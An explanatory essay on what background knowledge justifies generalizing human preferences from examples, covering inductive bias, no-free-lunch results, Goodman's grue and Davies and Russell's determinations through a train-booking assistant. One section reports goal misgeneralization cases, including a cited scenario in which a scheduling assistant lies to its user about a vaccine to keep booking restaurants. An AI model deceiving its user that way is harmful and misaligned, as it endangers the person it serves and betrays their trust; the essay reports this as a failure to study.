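# What background knowledge justifies generalizing human preferences from examples

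## Why examples alone do not settle what someone wants

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what a person wants from examples of what they choose, accept or rate highly. Film recommendation services do it, and so do companies that train AI assistants on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. The learner has to generalize, because the examples cover only some situations and it needs to act well in others. But any finite set of choices fits many different accounts of what the person wants, and those accounts imply different choices in situations the person has not yet faced.

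### One accepted trip and 128 rules

Suppose an assistant, human or software, books train trips for a traveller. Each trip is direct or involves a change, leaves in the morning or later, and is cheap or expensive. Directness, departure time and price are features, which are attributes used to describe and compare situations. Three features with two values each make eight kinds of trip. A rule for this traveller assigns "accept" or "reject" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some are easy to put into words, like "accept direct trips" or "accept anything cheap", but most are not. For example, one rule accepts direct morning trips only when they are expensive, and later trips with a change only when they are cheap. These 256 rules form the assistant's hypothesis space, the set of rules that a learner can consider.

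If the traveller accepts a direct, cheap morning trip, that eliminates the 128 rules under which the traveller would have refused it and leaves the other 128. For each of the seven remaining kinds of trip, the traveller accepts under 64 of the surviving rules and refuses under the other 64, because each surviving rule can be paired with another that differs only on that kind. Resemblance to the accepted trip does not affect this count. The split is the same for an expensive, direct morning trip, which differs only in price, as for a late, expensive trip with a change, which has nothing in common with the accepted one.

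More examples reduce the number of rules that fit, but the remaining rules still split evenly among the possible answers for any unseen case. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal, which have three two-valued features and are either tasty or not. Once the learner has seen six of the eight kinds of bowl, four rules remain. Whatever the learner guesses about the last two kinds, it is right on both under one rule, wrong on both under another, and right on one under the other two. After seven kinds, two rules remain, and they disagree about the eighth. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general result that with n kinds of case, k possible answers and m kinds observed, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules fit the observations, and for any unobserved kind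 exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each answer.

The traveller is also an easy case, because in the example only three features matter and the traveller never books the wrong train by mistake.

### Inductive bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in a 1980 technical report, *The need for biases in learning generalizations*, that a machine learner cannot generalize from examples without an inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything other than fit to the examples that makes a learner favour one generalization over another. The term does not imply a fault, as "bias" does in ordinary speech. Two years later, Utgoff and Mitchell restated the argument in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, writing that a learner without bias can do no better than random guessing on cases it has not observed.

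One way to supply a bias is to shrink the hypothesis space. The assistant could consider only the six rules that depend on a single feature, such as "accept direct trips", "accept trips with a change" or "accept morning trips". The same accepted trip would then leave three rules, "direct", "morning" and "cheap". The direct, expensive morning trip satisfies two of them and the late, expensive trip with a change satisfies none, so the assistant can begin to generalize.

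The alternative is to keep all 256 rules and weight them with a prior, the set of probabilities a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees the examples. Suppose the prior splits half the probability equally among the six one-feature rules and the other half equally among the remaining 250. After the accepted trip, the learner drops every rule that the example contradicts and rescales the rest. The probability that the traveller accepts the direct, expensive morning trip is then about 58%, and for the late, expensive trip with a change it is about 26%. If the prior had given all 256 rules the same probability, both figures would have stayed at 50%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the standard names for these two methods, restriction bias for excluding rules and preference bias for weighting them.

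Utgoff and Mitchell call a bias strong if it leaves few hypotheses to consider, and appropriate if it leads to correct inferences. The six-rule bias is very strong, but it is inappropriate for a traveller who wants trips that are both direct and cheap, because none of the six rules represents that preference.

Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematical account of machine learning, proves that a rule's error rate on the examples is probably close to its error rate on new cases if the hypothesis space has a limited capacity to fit arbitrary data and there are enough examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that the proof assumes the new cases come from the same source as the examples, and that it leaves open whether the space contains any good rule. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example in which an unknown function on the numbers 0 to 18 has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11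 for 11. In arithmetic modulo 19, the straight line that fits is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. The cubic beginning x³ − 4x² that fits gives 9 at 0. Each family has 361 members, so neither has an advantage in size. The cubic family looks contrived, and it is, but the three data points are no evidence against it, and the reader's objection comes from a sense of what functions tend to be like.

### Why counting confirmations does not help

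Repeated examples do not settle what someone wants, even if the traveller has accepted two hundred direct trips. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* sets out in detail. Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined before a certain time t has been green. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore grue as well as green, so the record contains as many confirmations of "all emeralds are grue" as of "all emeralds are green". But the two hypotheses predict different colours for the first emerald that anyone examines after t.

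The objection that "grue" is illegitimate because its definition mentions a time applies equally to "green". Someone whose language had "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) as its basic words would have to mention t to define "green".

A grue-like rule for the traveller would be to accept direct trips until the end of March and trips with a change from April on. Every direct trip the traveller accepts in February confirms this rule just as much as it confirms "accept direct trips". Adding the date as a fourth feature doubles the kinds of trip to 16 and raises the number of rules to 65,536. An assistant that has seen the traveller accept or reject all eight kinds before April is still left with 256 rules, one for each way of treating those kinds afterwards. Most people would ignore the date, and they would usually be right, but a traveller who starts a new job in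 April may well change habits. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge about travellers and jobs, which the booking record does not contain.

Goodman himself answered that people prefer the hypothesis whose terms are better "entrenched", meaning that people have used those terms, or terms covering the same things, in many more past generalizations. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has none. This is a plausible description of human practice, but it does not try to prove that the practice leads to truth, and it is little help to a learner with no history of generalizing, or with a strange one.

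### What the no-free-lunch theorems establish

David Wolpert published the best-known formal results in this area, the no-free-lunch theorems, in the 1990s. As he summarizes them in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), all learning algorithms perform equally under a uniform distribution over problems, where performance means accuracy on cases outside the training data. For the traveller, this means that every method of guessing is right half the time on unseen kinds of trip, averaged over the 256 rules. Wolpert rejects the reading that real problems are spread uniformly. Performance depends on how well an algorithm suits the problems it is used on, so defending an algorithm requires arguing for a particular distribution of problems, not just observing that the real one is uneven. The theorems also do not show that all algorithms are equally justified. Sterkenburg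 and Grünwald object that the uniform average is itself a drastic assumption, because it supposes that nothing anyone has seen bears on the next case. A weaker result holds without that assumption: no algorithm that works from data alone does well in every situation where some other such algorithm would. They add that many standard methods take a hypothesis space as an input alongside the data, and that such a method can be justified relative to the space. The choice of space still needs its own defence.

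A general bias toward simplicity may be enough for the real world. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks favour patterns a short computer program can generate, as the patterns in such problems tend to be. If so, the theorems may limit machine learning little in practice. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual rule with success on new cases, so the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle. Ebtekar and colleagues, who are mostly friendly to simplicity, concede that it depends on the language of description, and that any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in some language. They propose measuring simplicity relative to everything the learner already knows, which makes it depend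 on background knowledge again.

Favoring simple rules would eliminate the April rule and most of the 256. But it would not help the assistant choose between "direct", "morning" and "cheap", the choice it most needs to make, because these rules are equally simple.

### From rules to goals

Research on learning what people want mostly deals with richer objects than accept-or-reject rules. A demonstration is a person's action that a learner treats as evidence of what that person wants, such as the traveller buying the direct, cheap morning ticket in person. A reward function assigns numerical scores to situations or actions to represent what an agent wants. It might give a trip three points for being direct and one for being cheap, with the traveller accepting any trip that scores three or more.

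Reward functions make the ambiguity worse. If the point for cheapness is replaced with a point for a morning departure, the traveller still accepts exactly the direct trips. The two functions lead to different choices only when the traveller must choose between a direct trip that is cheap but leaves late and one that is expensive but leaves in the morning. So even someone who knew which of the 256 rules was correct would not yet know what the traveller wants.

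When a trained AI system infers the wrong goal from examples, the result can be goal misgeneralization, in which the system competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose a traveller wants direct trains, and on their usual route these were always the cheapest. An assistant that has learned to look for low fares will book perfectly on that route, but on a new route where direct trains are expensive, it will book the cheapest journey, with two changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) stresses that this can happen even when the designers have specified the objective correctly. In one case described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a game-playing agent received a reward if and only if it collected a coin, but it learned to go to the end of the level instead.

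A scenario in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is closer to the traveller's case. An assistant that schedules a user's meetings has learned to put them in restaurants. When restaurants become a health risk, it keeps booking them and lies to the user about how well a vaccine works so that the user will go. The assistant is competent at scheduling and persuasion, but it learned the wrong goal. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the two possible goals as "at a restaurant" and "where the user would like to meet", and the user's earlier meetings fit both.

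### Justifying, acquiring and checking the missing knowledge

What knowledge would justify the assistant's generalization is a question of logic and probability, and the answer does not depend on how any learner works. Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, calls this the justification problem, which is to specify background knowledge that makes the conclusion follow when added to the facts about the example. Similarity alone does not justify the inference. If two children are alike in the right ways, one could infer the second child's shirt size from the first's, but no degree of likeness justifies inferring that the second is named Skippy because the first is. The difference lies in what people know about names and shirts. Davies credits Goodman as perhaps the first to take such background criteria seriously, under the name "overhypotheses".

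Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner cannot get this knowledge from experience with other travellers alone. Even if the assistant knows the complete rules of a thousand earlier travellers, the next traveller could logically have any of the 256 rules, and equally many possible continuations of the record begin with each one. Past travellers are informative only to a learner that already expects travellers to resemble one another. The same argument applies to evolution. In a toy population of creatures whose responses start out uniformly random, those that survive three days of selection do no better than chance on the fourth. Some initial bias has to come from outside the data, although it may be much weaker and more general than "this traveller cares about directness".

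Utgoff and Mitchell proposed a test of whether a learner has the right background knowledge, or bias. If the examples are correctly labelled and no hypothesis in the learner's space fits them, the bias is inappropriate. With the six one-feature rules, three choices can be enough to show this. A traveller who accepts the direct, cheap morning trip, refuses the same trip when it is expensive, and refuses a late, cheap trip with a change has contradicted all six. But the test detects a bias only when the examples contradict it. The assistant that learned to look for low fares on the old route met no such contradiction, and its bookings there were identical to those of an assistant that had learned to look for direct trains.

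## Determination: knowing what a preference depends on

On the old route, one assistant treated the traveller's choices as depending on price and the other on directness. People often know what a choice depends on before they know what the choice will be. A travel agent may be confident that a new client's answer will depend on whether a trip is direct, without knowing whether this client insists on direct trains or enjoys a stop along the way. Davies and Russell (1987), in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, worked out the logical form of this knowledge and showed that it can make a generalization from a single example valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

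### What a single case can support

Davies and Russell start from the general form of an inference by analogy. Someone has examined one case, the source S, and wants to know about another, the target T. The two share a property P, and the source also has a property Q:

- P(S) and Q(S)
- P(T)
- therefore Q(T)

If S is the direct, cheap morning trip the traveller accepted, T might be a direct, expensive trip later in the day. P is then "is direct" and Q is "is acceptable to the traveller".

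Arguments of this form range from good to worthless. In Davies and Russell's example, Bob and John each own a 1982 Mustang GLX V6 hatchback. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too, but if John's car is red, that is no reason to think Bob's is. Both arguments have true premises and the same form, so the difference in their strength must come from background knowledge. Finding that knowledge is the justification problem from the previous section.

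The similarity between two cases is not enough to show which conclusions carry over from one to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill held a simple version of the view that more similarity makes a conclusion safer: if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in a further one is 0.9. Davies and Russell argue against this view with an example. Someone has looked closely at one red robin, whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak has a scratch on it. It is reasonable to expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to expect a scratch. Yet the similarity is the same in both inferences, since the observer knows only that both birds are red robins. Davies points out that a better measure of similarity would not help, because any measure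 that ignores the conclusion gives the same score for the legs as for the scratch. The usual standards for generalizing from many cases do not separate the two conclusions either. Each has one supporting case and no counterexample, and "scratched" is an ordinary word, unlike Goodman's "grue".

Adding the rule "all P are Q" has the opposite defect, because it makes the example unnecessary. If every 1982 Mustang of this type is worth $3,500, we can conclude that Bob's car is worth that much without looking at John's. An assistant that already had the rule "this traveller accepts direct trips" would not need to see the traveller accept one. Davies and Russell call this the non-redundancy problem. To avoid it, the background knowledge and the facts about the target must not be enough to imply the conclusion without the example. They point out that much of what researchers called machine learning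 had this defect. When the robot Shakey "learned" a sequence of actions for reaching a goal, its planner could have derived the same sequence from the start, but had not done so until the goal came up.

### Three ways to define determination

The knowledge that solves both problems is weaker than a rule but still does more than similarity can. Davies gives the example of cars leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone may assume that either all of them have to pay a toll or none of them do, without knowing which. Watching one car is then enough to find out about the rest. In symbols, where ∀x means "for every x", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not", the assumption is:

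(∀x P(x) ⇒ Q(x)) ∨ (∀x P(x) ⇒ ¬Q(x))

One P that is also Q rules out the right-hand alternative, so the left-hand one must be true, and the conclusion about any other P follows from it. Without the observed case, both alternatives would remain open and the conclusion would not follow.

Many attributes have more than two values, and for these Davies and Russell borrow the idea of functional dependency from the theory of databases:

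∀x,y F(x) = F(y) ⇒ G(x) = G(y)

F determines G if any two cases that agree on F also agree on G. F can be a list of attributes, as when a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value. In Davies's later telling, Bob knows this but cannot calculate what his car is worth. Then Sue, who has a matching car, tells him she was offered $3,500 for it as a trade-in, and he can conclude that his would get about the same. If her offer had been $500, the same background knowledge would have led him to $500. The list does not determine a car's colour, so Bob cannot infer his car's colour from hers.

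Davies and Russell wanted one definition that covers both of these forms and mixtures of them. First-order logic, the standard formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not", makes this difficult because a statement can be true or false, but "true" cannot be the value of an attribute. They solve this with what they call a polar variable, a sign i placed in front of a formula to mean "whether or not". For example, among student athletes, a student's school, year, sport and whether or not the student is female might together determine who the coach is and whether or not the student has to do sit-ups.

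Let Σ[x, y] be a description of a case x by its determining features, whose values are y, and let X[x, z] be a description of the same case by its outcome, whose value is z. Then Σ determines X, written Σ ≻ X, if and only if

∀y,z [ (∃x Σ[x, y] ∧ X[x, z]) ⇒ (∀x Σ[x, y] ⇒ X[x, z]) ]

where ∃x means "there is at least one x" and ∧ means "and". In words, if even one case has certain feature values and a certain outcome, then every case with those feature values has that outcome. Suppose that whether or not a trip is direct determines whether or not the traveller accepts it. The definition then amounts to four conditional statements. If the traveller accepts one direct trip, the traveller accepts them all, and if the traveller refuses one, the traveller refuses them all. The other two statements are the same for trips with a change.

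Ordinary rules are a special case of determinations. If the traveller accepts every direct trip, then the traveller accepts either all of them or none. The reverse does not hold, so determination is the weaker claim. The description Σ can also include conditions that limit where the determination applies. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, income determines the tax rate of a US citizen who has no deductions and earns everything from a corporate employer, which excludes the self-employed.

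### Answering a question from one matching case

Davies and Russell turned the definition into a procedure for a computer program that answers questions from a database. The program can look an answer up or derive it from an ordinary rule, and determination gives it a third option. In their example, someone asks for Jack's native language, and the database holds these facts:

| | Nationality | Sex | Height | Native language |
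|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | UK | male | 6′ | ? |
| Giuseppe | Italy | male | 6′ | Italian |
| Jill | UK | female | 5′10″ | English |

The program first looks for a determination whose outcome is native language, and finds that nationality determines it, except for the Swiss. It then looks up Jack's nationality, which is British, and searches for someone else who is British. It finds Jill, reads her language, and returns "English" for Jack.

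A program that counted shared attributes would have picked Giuseppe and answered "Italian", because he matches Jack on sex and height, while Jill matches Jack only on nationality. This program doesn't use Giuseppe's record or anyone's height. If the database listed Jill's birthplace as London but not her nationality, the program could still succeed with a rule connecting birthplace to nationality.

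The procedure also saves much searching. Davies and Russell compare it with a database that holds a separate price rule for each of 7,500 car models, where finding the right rule takes 3,750 attempts on average. A single determination and a stock of example cars replace all those rules, and the program reaches the price in four steps. If nobody else in the database were British, the procedure would find no matching case and give no answer about Jack.

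### What the traveller's one acceptance now settles

Suppose the assistant now knows that whether a trip is direct is all that determines whether the traveller accepts it. Only four of the 256 rules are compatible with that: accept everything, accept direct trips only, accept trips with a change only, and accept nothing. The accepted trip was direct, cheap and in the morning, so only the first two rules remain. Under both, the traveller accepts every direct trip, so the assistant can book an expensive one in the evening with complete confidence. The assistant still has to ask about trips with a change, because the two rules give different answers for them.

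Other assumptions give other results:

| What the assistant assumes | Rules at the start | Rules after one acceptance | Other kinds of trip settled (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 128 | 0 |
| The traveller accepts all direct trips or none | 32 | 16 | 3 |
| Directness determines acceptance | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Directness and price together determine acceptance | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| All three features together determine acceptance | 256 | 128 | 0 |
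| The traveller accepts direct trips and no others | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The last row is the plain rule, which gives an answer for all seven kinds of trip before the traveller has accepted anything. The row above it is true of any traveller who follows one of the 256 rules, but it doesn't help us generalize, because it extends the acceptance only to trips of the same kind. Adding a feature to a true determination can never make it false, so a cautious designer might list everything that could matter. But every unnecessary feature shrinks the group of trips we can generalize to from one example, and the next section covers how many more examples this requires.

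The same reasoning can give wrong predictions if its assumption is false. Suppose the traveller accepts only direct trips, but the assistant assumes that time of day determines acceptance. Four rules are again possible at the start. The accepted morning trip leaves two, "accept everything" and "accept morning trips only", and both imply that the traveller will accept any other morning trip. Of the three other kinds of morning trip, the assistant is right about the direct one and wrong about the two with a change. Its argument has the same form as before and is still valid, but it is not sound, because a sound argument also needs true premises.

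More examples can make the error worse. If the traveller next accepts a direct evening trip, the only rule left is "accept everything", and the assistant is wrongly certain that the traveller would accept each of the four kinds of trip with a change. Only a refusal can expose the error, for example if the traveller turns down a morning trip with a change after accepting a direct one. A learner that spread its prior over all 256 rules would still have given some probability to a refusal. An assistant that reasons deductively from a false determination treats its conclusions as certain, so it has no reason to ask.

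### Moving the induction up a level

If the argument from one trip to the next is now deductive, all the uncertainty must be in the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this does little to solve the problem of justification, since establishing a determination is "at least as difficult as justifying the original analogical argument". In many useful analogies, nobody knows the determining features. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S shape, which researchers had previously seen only with morphine. He conjectured that it might also relieve pain like morphine, and later tests showed that it did. But he didn't know which features determine whether a compound relieves pain. Researchers who test drugs on animals today don't know all the determining features either, and they run the tests partly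 to catch reactions that no theory predicts.

Weitzenfeld (1984), in *Valid Reasoning by Analogy*, describes analogy as valid reasoning from a premise that is often uncertain, but that people may have good reasons to believe. Waters (1986), in *Taking Analogical Inference Seriously*, explains the idea with house prices. An estate agent values a house by finding a similar one that sold recently. The premise is that the same market forces set both prices, so if all the factors that influence price match, the prices match too. The agent does not need to understand how the market turns those factors into a price. If no recent sale matches exactly, the agent takes the closest and adjusts for differences, such as an extra bedroom, which is one source of error. Waters calls the evidence for the premise the "inductive shell" around the argument's valid core.

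On Waters's reading, Charles Darwin used the same pattern when he argued from selective breeding to natural selection. Darwin wrote that the laws of inheritance were "quite unknown", but he had good reason to think they were the same for farm animals and wild ones. So if breeders could produce large changes by accumulating small variations, nature could too.

The encyclopedia is right that a determination needs evidence and is a broader claim than any one inference drawn from it. But it needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose half of a travel agent's past clients accepted only direct trains and the other half accepted only trips with a stop. Together they give no overall support to the rule "clients accept direct trips", but every one of them is evidence that directness determines what a client accepts. The agent can therefore have strong grounds for the determination without knowing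 which kind of trip the next client will accept, and in that situation one example from the client is informative. Extending the pattern to the next client is still induction, which assumes that clients resemble one another in this respect.

### Determinations with exceptions

A strict determination allows no exceptions, but most that come to mind have some. Davies describes how a person meeting foreigners might first conclude that nationality determines native language, then meet people from Switzerland, India and Canada. In the database example, Davies and Russell wrote an exception for the Swiss into the rule. That works when someone can list the exceptions in advance, but their rule would still give wrong answers about Canadians.

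The difficulty is greater with people's preferences. Some of the determinations Davies and Russell list have almost no exceptions, such as that a zip code determines a US state. The ones nearest to preferences are "social class and location determine buying patterns" and "upbringing and education determine political leaning". These are false as strict statements, since siblings who went to the same schools often vote differently. A valid argument from a false premise gives its conclusion no support, even if the premise is true of nearly everyone.

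Adding features can account for some exceptions. If the traveller accepts direct trips except during rail strikes, then directness and the presence of a strike together determine acceptance. But the assistant cannot infer anything about strike weeks from a trip accepted in a normal week, and for many exceptions nobody knows which feature to add. The traveller might refuse a direct train because they slept badly or pressed the wrong button. Davies concedes that people cannot specify exceptionless determinations for complicated outcomes. As replacements, he points to determinations that hold by default until there is reason to set them aside, and to uniformity, the statistical counterpart of determination.

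### Norton and Bartha on local facts

The philosopher John Norton denies that any general logical form separates good analogical inferences from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he describes a pattern in which philosophers propose a schema, meet counterexamples, add conditions and then meet new counterexamples. For instance, George Joyce, who wrote a logic textbook, required a causal connection between the property two things share and the inferred property. But living under water is causally connected with having gills, and whales live under water without them.

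Norton argues instead that each good analogy rests on a fact about the particular systems involved, which he calls the fact of analogy. His simplest case is Galileo's 1610 discovery of mountains on the moon. Through his telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, grow and then merge with it, as happens when the rising sun catches mountain peaks on earth. The fact of analogy is that the dark patterns on the moon, like shadows on earth, are made by objects blocking straight rays of sunlight. Once Galileo accepted that, he could use geometry to infer that the mountains existed and that the tallest was about four miles high. The risk was in accepting the fact, because some other process might have produced the same moving patches.

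Although Norton rejects schemas, his view resembles Davies and Russell's more than one would expect. Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, replying to a 2018 draft of Norton's book, points out that in some of Norton's examples the fact of analogy can take the form of a determination. The definition of determination is general, but whether this traveller's choices depend on directness or on time of day is a local fact about the traveller, which the assistant cannot learn from the definition. Davies and Russell give the form of such a fact, but they do not claim that logic can establish which facts of that form are true. Norton's criticism counts against judging analogies by their form alone, which Davies and Russell do not attempt.

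Bartha agrees with Norton that there is no universal schema, but argues that Norton's theory covers too few cases. Often nobody knows the general fact until an analogy leads to it. For example, the three medians of a triangle, the lines from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side, meet at one point. A mathematician may guess from this that the four medians of a tetrahedron also meet at one point. The guess is sensible and correct, but the general theorem that covers both shapes usually comes later, from following up the analogy.

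For such cases Bartha proposes a looser test. The source must have a clear connection between certain critical factors and the outcome. At least one of those factors must also be present in the target, and none may be known to be absent. Passing the test shows only that the analogy's conclusion is plausible enough to be worth investigating.

Norton (2020) replies in *Author's responses* that Bartha has mistaken a theory of what justifies an analogy for a theory of how scientists find one. Scientists' inference can be justified even if they don't know the fact of analogy or can't state it. But if there is no such fact, the inference is a fallacy, however sensible it looked. Norton takes an example from Bartha's paper, in which some nineteenth-century physicists thought that the separate lines in the light from hydrogen were like the harmonics of a violin string. The lines turned out to come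 from quantum jumps inside the atom, so on Norton's view the analogy never justified anything.

The two standards suit different decisions by an assistant. Suppose it knows that the traveller took a direct train last month to be on time for a meeting, and that there is also a meeting at the end of the next trip. By Bartha's test, the idea that the traveller wants a direct train again is worth taking seriously, so the assistant has reason to ask. Booking without asking calls for something closer to Norton's standard, because the booking is a mistake if the traveller's choice does not in fact depend on the meeting. Norton's view also implies, awkwardly, that an assistant could be justified in generalizing from one trip even if neither it nor its designers know what the traveller's choices depend on. Davies similarly holds that the determination must be true, but that a learner need not contain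 an explicit statement of it.

### Where determinations could come from

Davies and Russell left mostly open how to acquire determinations, but they sketched four methods. One is to deduce a determination from other facts. If the traveller accepts exactly the trips that an employer will pay for, and the employer pays or refuses according to whether a trip is direct, then directness determines acceptance.

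A learner could also infer a determination from specific rules. "Italians speak Italian" and "Poles speak Polish" name different languages but have the same form, which suggests that nationality determines language. Narrower determinations could likewise support a broader one. If directness determines what commuters accept and also what tourists accept, it may determine what travellers in general accept. Both methods require the learner to have some generalizations already. Experts could also supply determinations, since they may find it easier to list the factors behind a decision than to state the complete rule.

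The remaining method is to calculate from individual cases how far one set of features determines an outcome. When Davies and Russell wrote their paper, they were running experiments of this general kind with CYC, a large database of common-sense knowledge, and building systems to forecast markets and to diagnose machine faults from sound. They called the early results very promising but gave no figures.

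The method cannot identify what a preference depends on from accepted examples alone. By definition, a determination is false only if two cases agree on the features and differ in the outcome. A history of only the trips the traveller accepted cannot include such a pair, because every outcome is the same. Directness would appear to determine acceptance perfectly, and so would price, departure time and seat colour.

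## Relevance, exceptions and the number of examples needed

A feature can determine an answer without making any difference to it. In a record of only accepted trips, for example, even seat colour determines the traveller's answer. Davies gives two more examples. The colour of someone's shirt determines how many steps the Statue of Liberty has, because the number of steps never changes. A person's zip code and how nice the neighbours are together determine which US state the person lives in, because the zip code is enough by itself. Allowing irrelevant features is useful when drawing a conclusion, but it does not help anyone decide which facts to collect.

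### Relevant features

For that purpose Davies defines relevance. A feature F is relevant to an outcome G if and only if there is some set of features D such that:

- F is in D
- D determines G
- D without F does not determine G

A determining set can include features it doesn't need, so a feature is relevant only if at least one determining set would no longer determine the answer without it. The neighbours' niceness is therefore not relevant. Neither is any feature in the record of accepted trips, because even the empty set of features determines the answer there.

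A relevant feature can still be superfluous in some other set of features. A state's capital determines the state, and so does a zip code, so both are relevant even though either one is enough. On the traveller's old route, direct trains were always the cheapest, so directness and price each determine acceptance, and both are relevant. If we include routes where direct trains are expensive, price no longer determines what a traveller who simply wants direct trains will accept, so it stops being relevant. Relevance therefore depends on the range of cases, and a record from one route may not show what is relevant on another.

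### Uniformity, and why to average over kinds

Uniformity is Davies's replacement for determination when there are exceptions. It measures how probable it is that two cases alike in F are also alike in G:

U(G | F) = (1/p) Σᵢ wᵢ Pr{ G(x) = G(y) | F(x) = F(y) = Pᵢ }

Here P₁ to Pₚ are the values of F that the observer has seen, x and y are two random cases that share one of those values, and wᵢ is a weight for the quality of the sample with that value. Davies leaves open how to set the weights, but sets them all to 1 when nothing is known about sample quality.

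The formula gives each kind of case equal weight, however many individuals belong to it. Davies explains this choice with an example. A visitor to a desert island sees one bird of an unfamiliar species, a "shreeble", and it is green. The visitor wants to know how likely the next shreeble is to be green. Of the ten other species the visitor knows, nine are very uniform in colour. The tenth, the "variabird", varies a lot and is far more numerous.

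Suppose that two birds from the same uniform species always match in colour, that two variabirds match one time in ten, and that variabirds make up 90% of all birds. Averaging the match rate over the nine uniform species and the variabirds gives (9 × 1 + 0.1)/10 = 0.91. Another method is to draw random pairs of birds and keep only the same-species pairs. Pairs of variabirds make up 81% of all pairs, while same-species pairs from the other nine species together make up only about 0.1%. Nearly all the pairs kept are therefore variabirds, and the proportion that match in colour is about 0.10.

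Both figures are correct, but the second measures how often two random birds of the same species match. The first is the right one for the shreeble, because the large number of variabirds is no reason to think that a new species resembles them. Similarly, a travel agent who wants to know how much one accepted trip reveals about a new client should average over past clients, giving each equal weight. Otherwise one erratic client with 900 bookings would outweigh nine consistent clients who made 100 between them.

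The average uniformity of 0.91 leaves out the variation among the ten species, none of which has that value. If the shreeble is equally likely to resemble any of them, a second green shreeble raises the probability that the third is green to about 99%, while a second shreeble of another colour lowers it to 10%. Expressing this variation requires a hierarchical prior, which assigns a probability to each level of uniformity a new kind might have.

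With equal weights, superfluous features can also lower uniformity, although Davies intended it to tolerate them. Suppose a traveller accepts every direct trip and half the trips with a change, so that two trips with a change get the same answer half the time. The uniformity of acceptance given directness is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Now suppose we also record at which of three stations the change takes place, which doesn't matter to the traveller. There is still one kind of direct trip but now three kinds with a change, so uniformity falls to (1 + 3 × 0.5)/4 = 0.625.

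Database researchers face the same choice when they look for dependencies that almost hold in messy records. Many of their measures weight each group by its size. *Top-k Approximate Functional Dependency Discovery* (2026) describes one called pdep, which amounts to picking a random record and then another from the same group. For the birds it gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Weighting by size makes sense for someone cleaning up an existing table, where the large groups contain most of the errors, but not for someone about to meet a new species.

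### Measuring relevance

A high uniformity may mean only that the outcome hardly ever varies. Davies therefore defines the statistical relevance of F to G as the difference that knowing F makes:

R(F, G) = | U(G | F) − Pr{ G(x) = G(y) } |

If a traveller accepts only direct trips, half of all trips are direct, and directness is unrelated to departure time, then two random trips get the same answer half the time. Two trips alike in directness always get the same answer, so directness has a relevance of 0.5. Two trips alike in departure time get the same answer only half the time, so departure time has a relevance of 0. In the record of accepted trips, every feature has a uniformity of 1 and a relevance of 0, which is correct because the record contains no evidence about which features matter.

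Checking features one at a time can miss some that matter. Suppose a traveller accepts expensive direct trains and cheap trains with a change. She refuses cheap direct trains because they are crowded, and expensive trains with a change because they are a bad deal. If the four combinations are equally common, knowing only directness or only price does not change the probability that two answers match. Each feature has a statistical relevance of 0, but together they determine the answer, and both are relevant by the logical definition.

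Every booking in a database has its own reference number, so no two bookings can share a number and differ in whether they were accepted. The reference number therefore appears to determine acceptance perfectly. *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues, 2023) compared the available measures of dependency on real tables in which the dependencies a human designer would have intended were marked. Measures ranked these dependencies well only when correctly normalized, and the paper recommended one called μ⁺. This measure takes the fraction of the original disagreement that remains after grouping and increases it when there are nearly as many groups as records, which counts against features like reference numbers.

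### Writing the bias down as a sentence

A learner's assumptions about relevance are often hidden in its design, for example in the features it records. Russell and Grosof (1990), in *Declarative Bias*, show that committing to a hypothesis space is equivalent to believing a certain logical sentence, which they call the declarative bias. In the simplest case, the sentence states that one of the hypotheses in the space is true. If an assistant considers only the four rules that ignore everything but directness, it is committed to the sentence "directness determines acceptance", even if nobody wrote it down.

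Writing down a background assumption lets people dispute it. The six-rule assistant from the start of the discussion assumes that "this traveller's answer depends on exactly one of directness, departure time and price". A colleague who knows that the traveller wants trips to be both direct and cheap can object to that sentence before the assistant books anything, but might read the list of six rules and find nothing wrong with any of them.

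In *A Sketch of Autonomous Learning using Declarative Bias* (1990), Russell and Grosof describe learning as two derivations. The learner first derives a suitable bias for the new concept from its background knowledge of the domain, then deduces the concept from that bias and the facts about the examples. Two learners with the same program can therefore generalize differently if their background knowledge differs.

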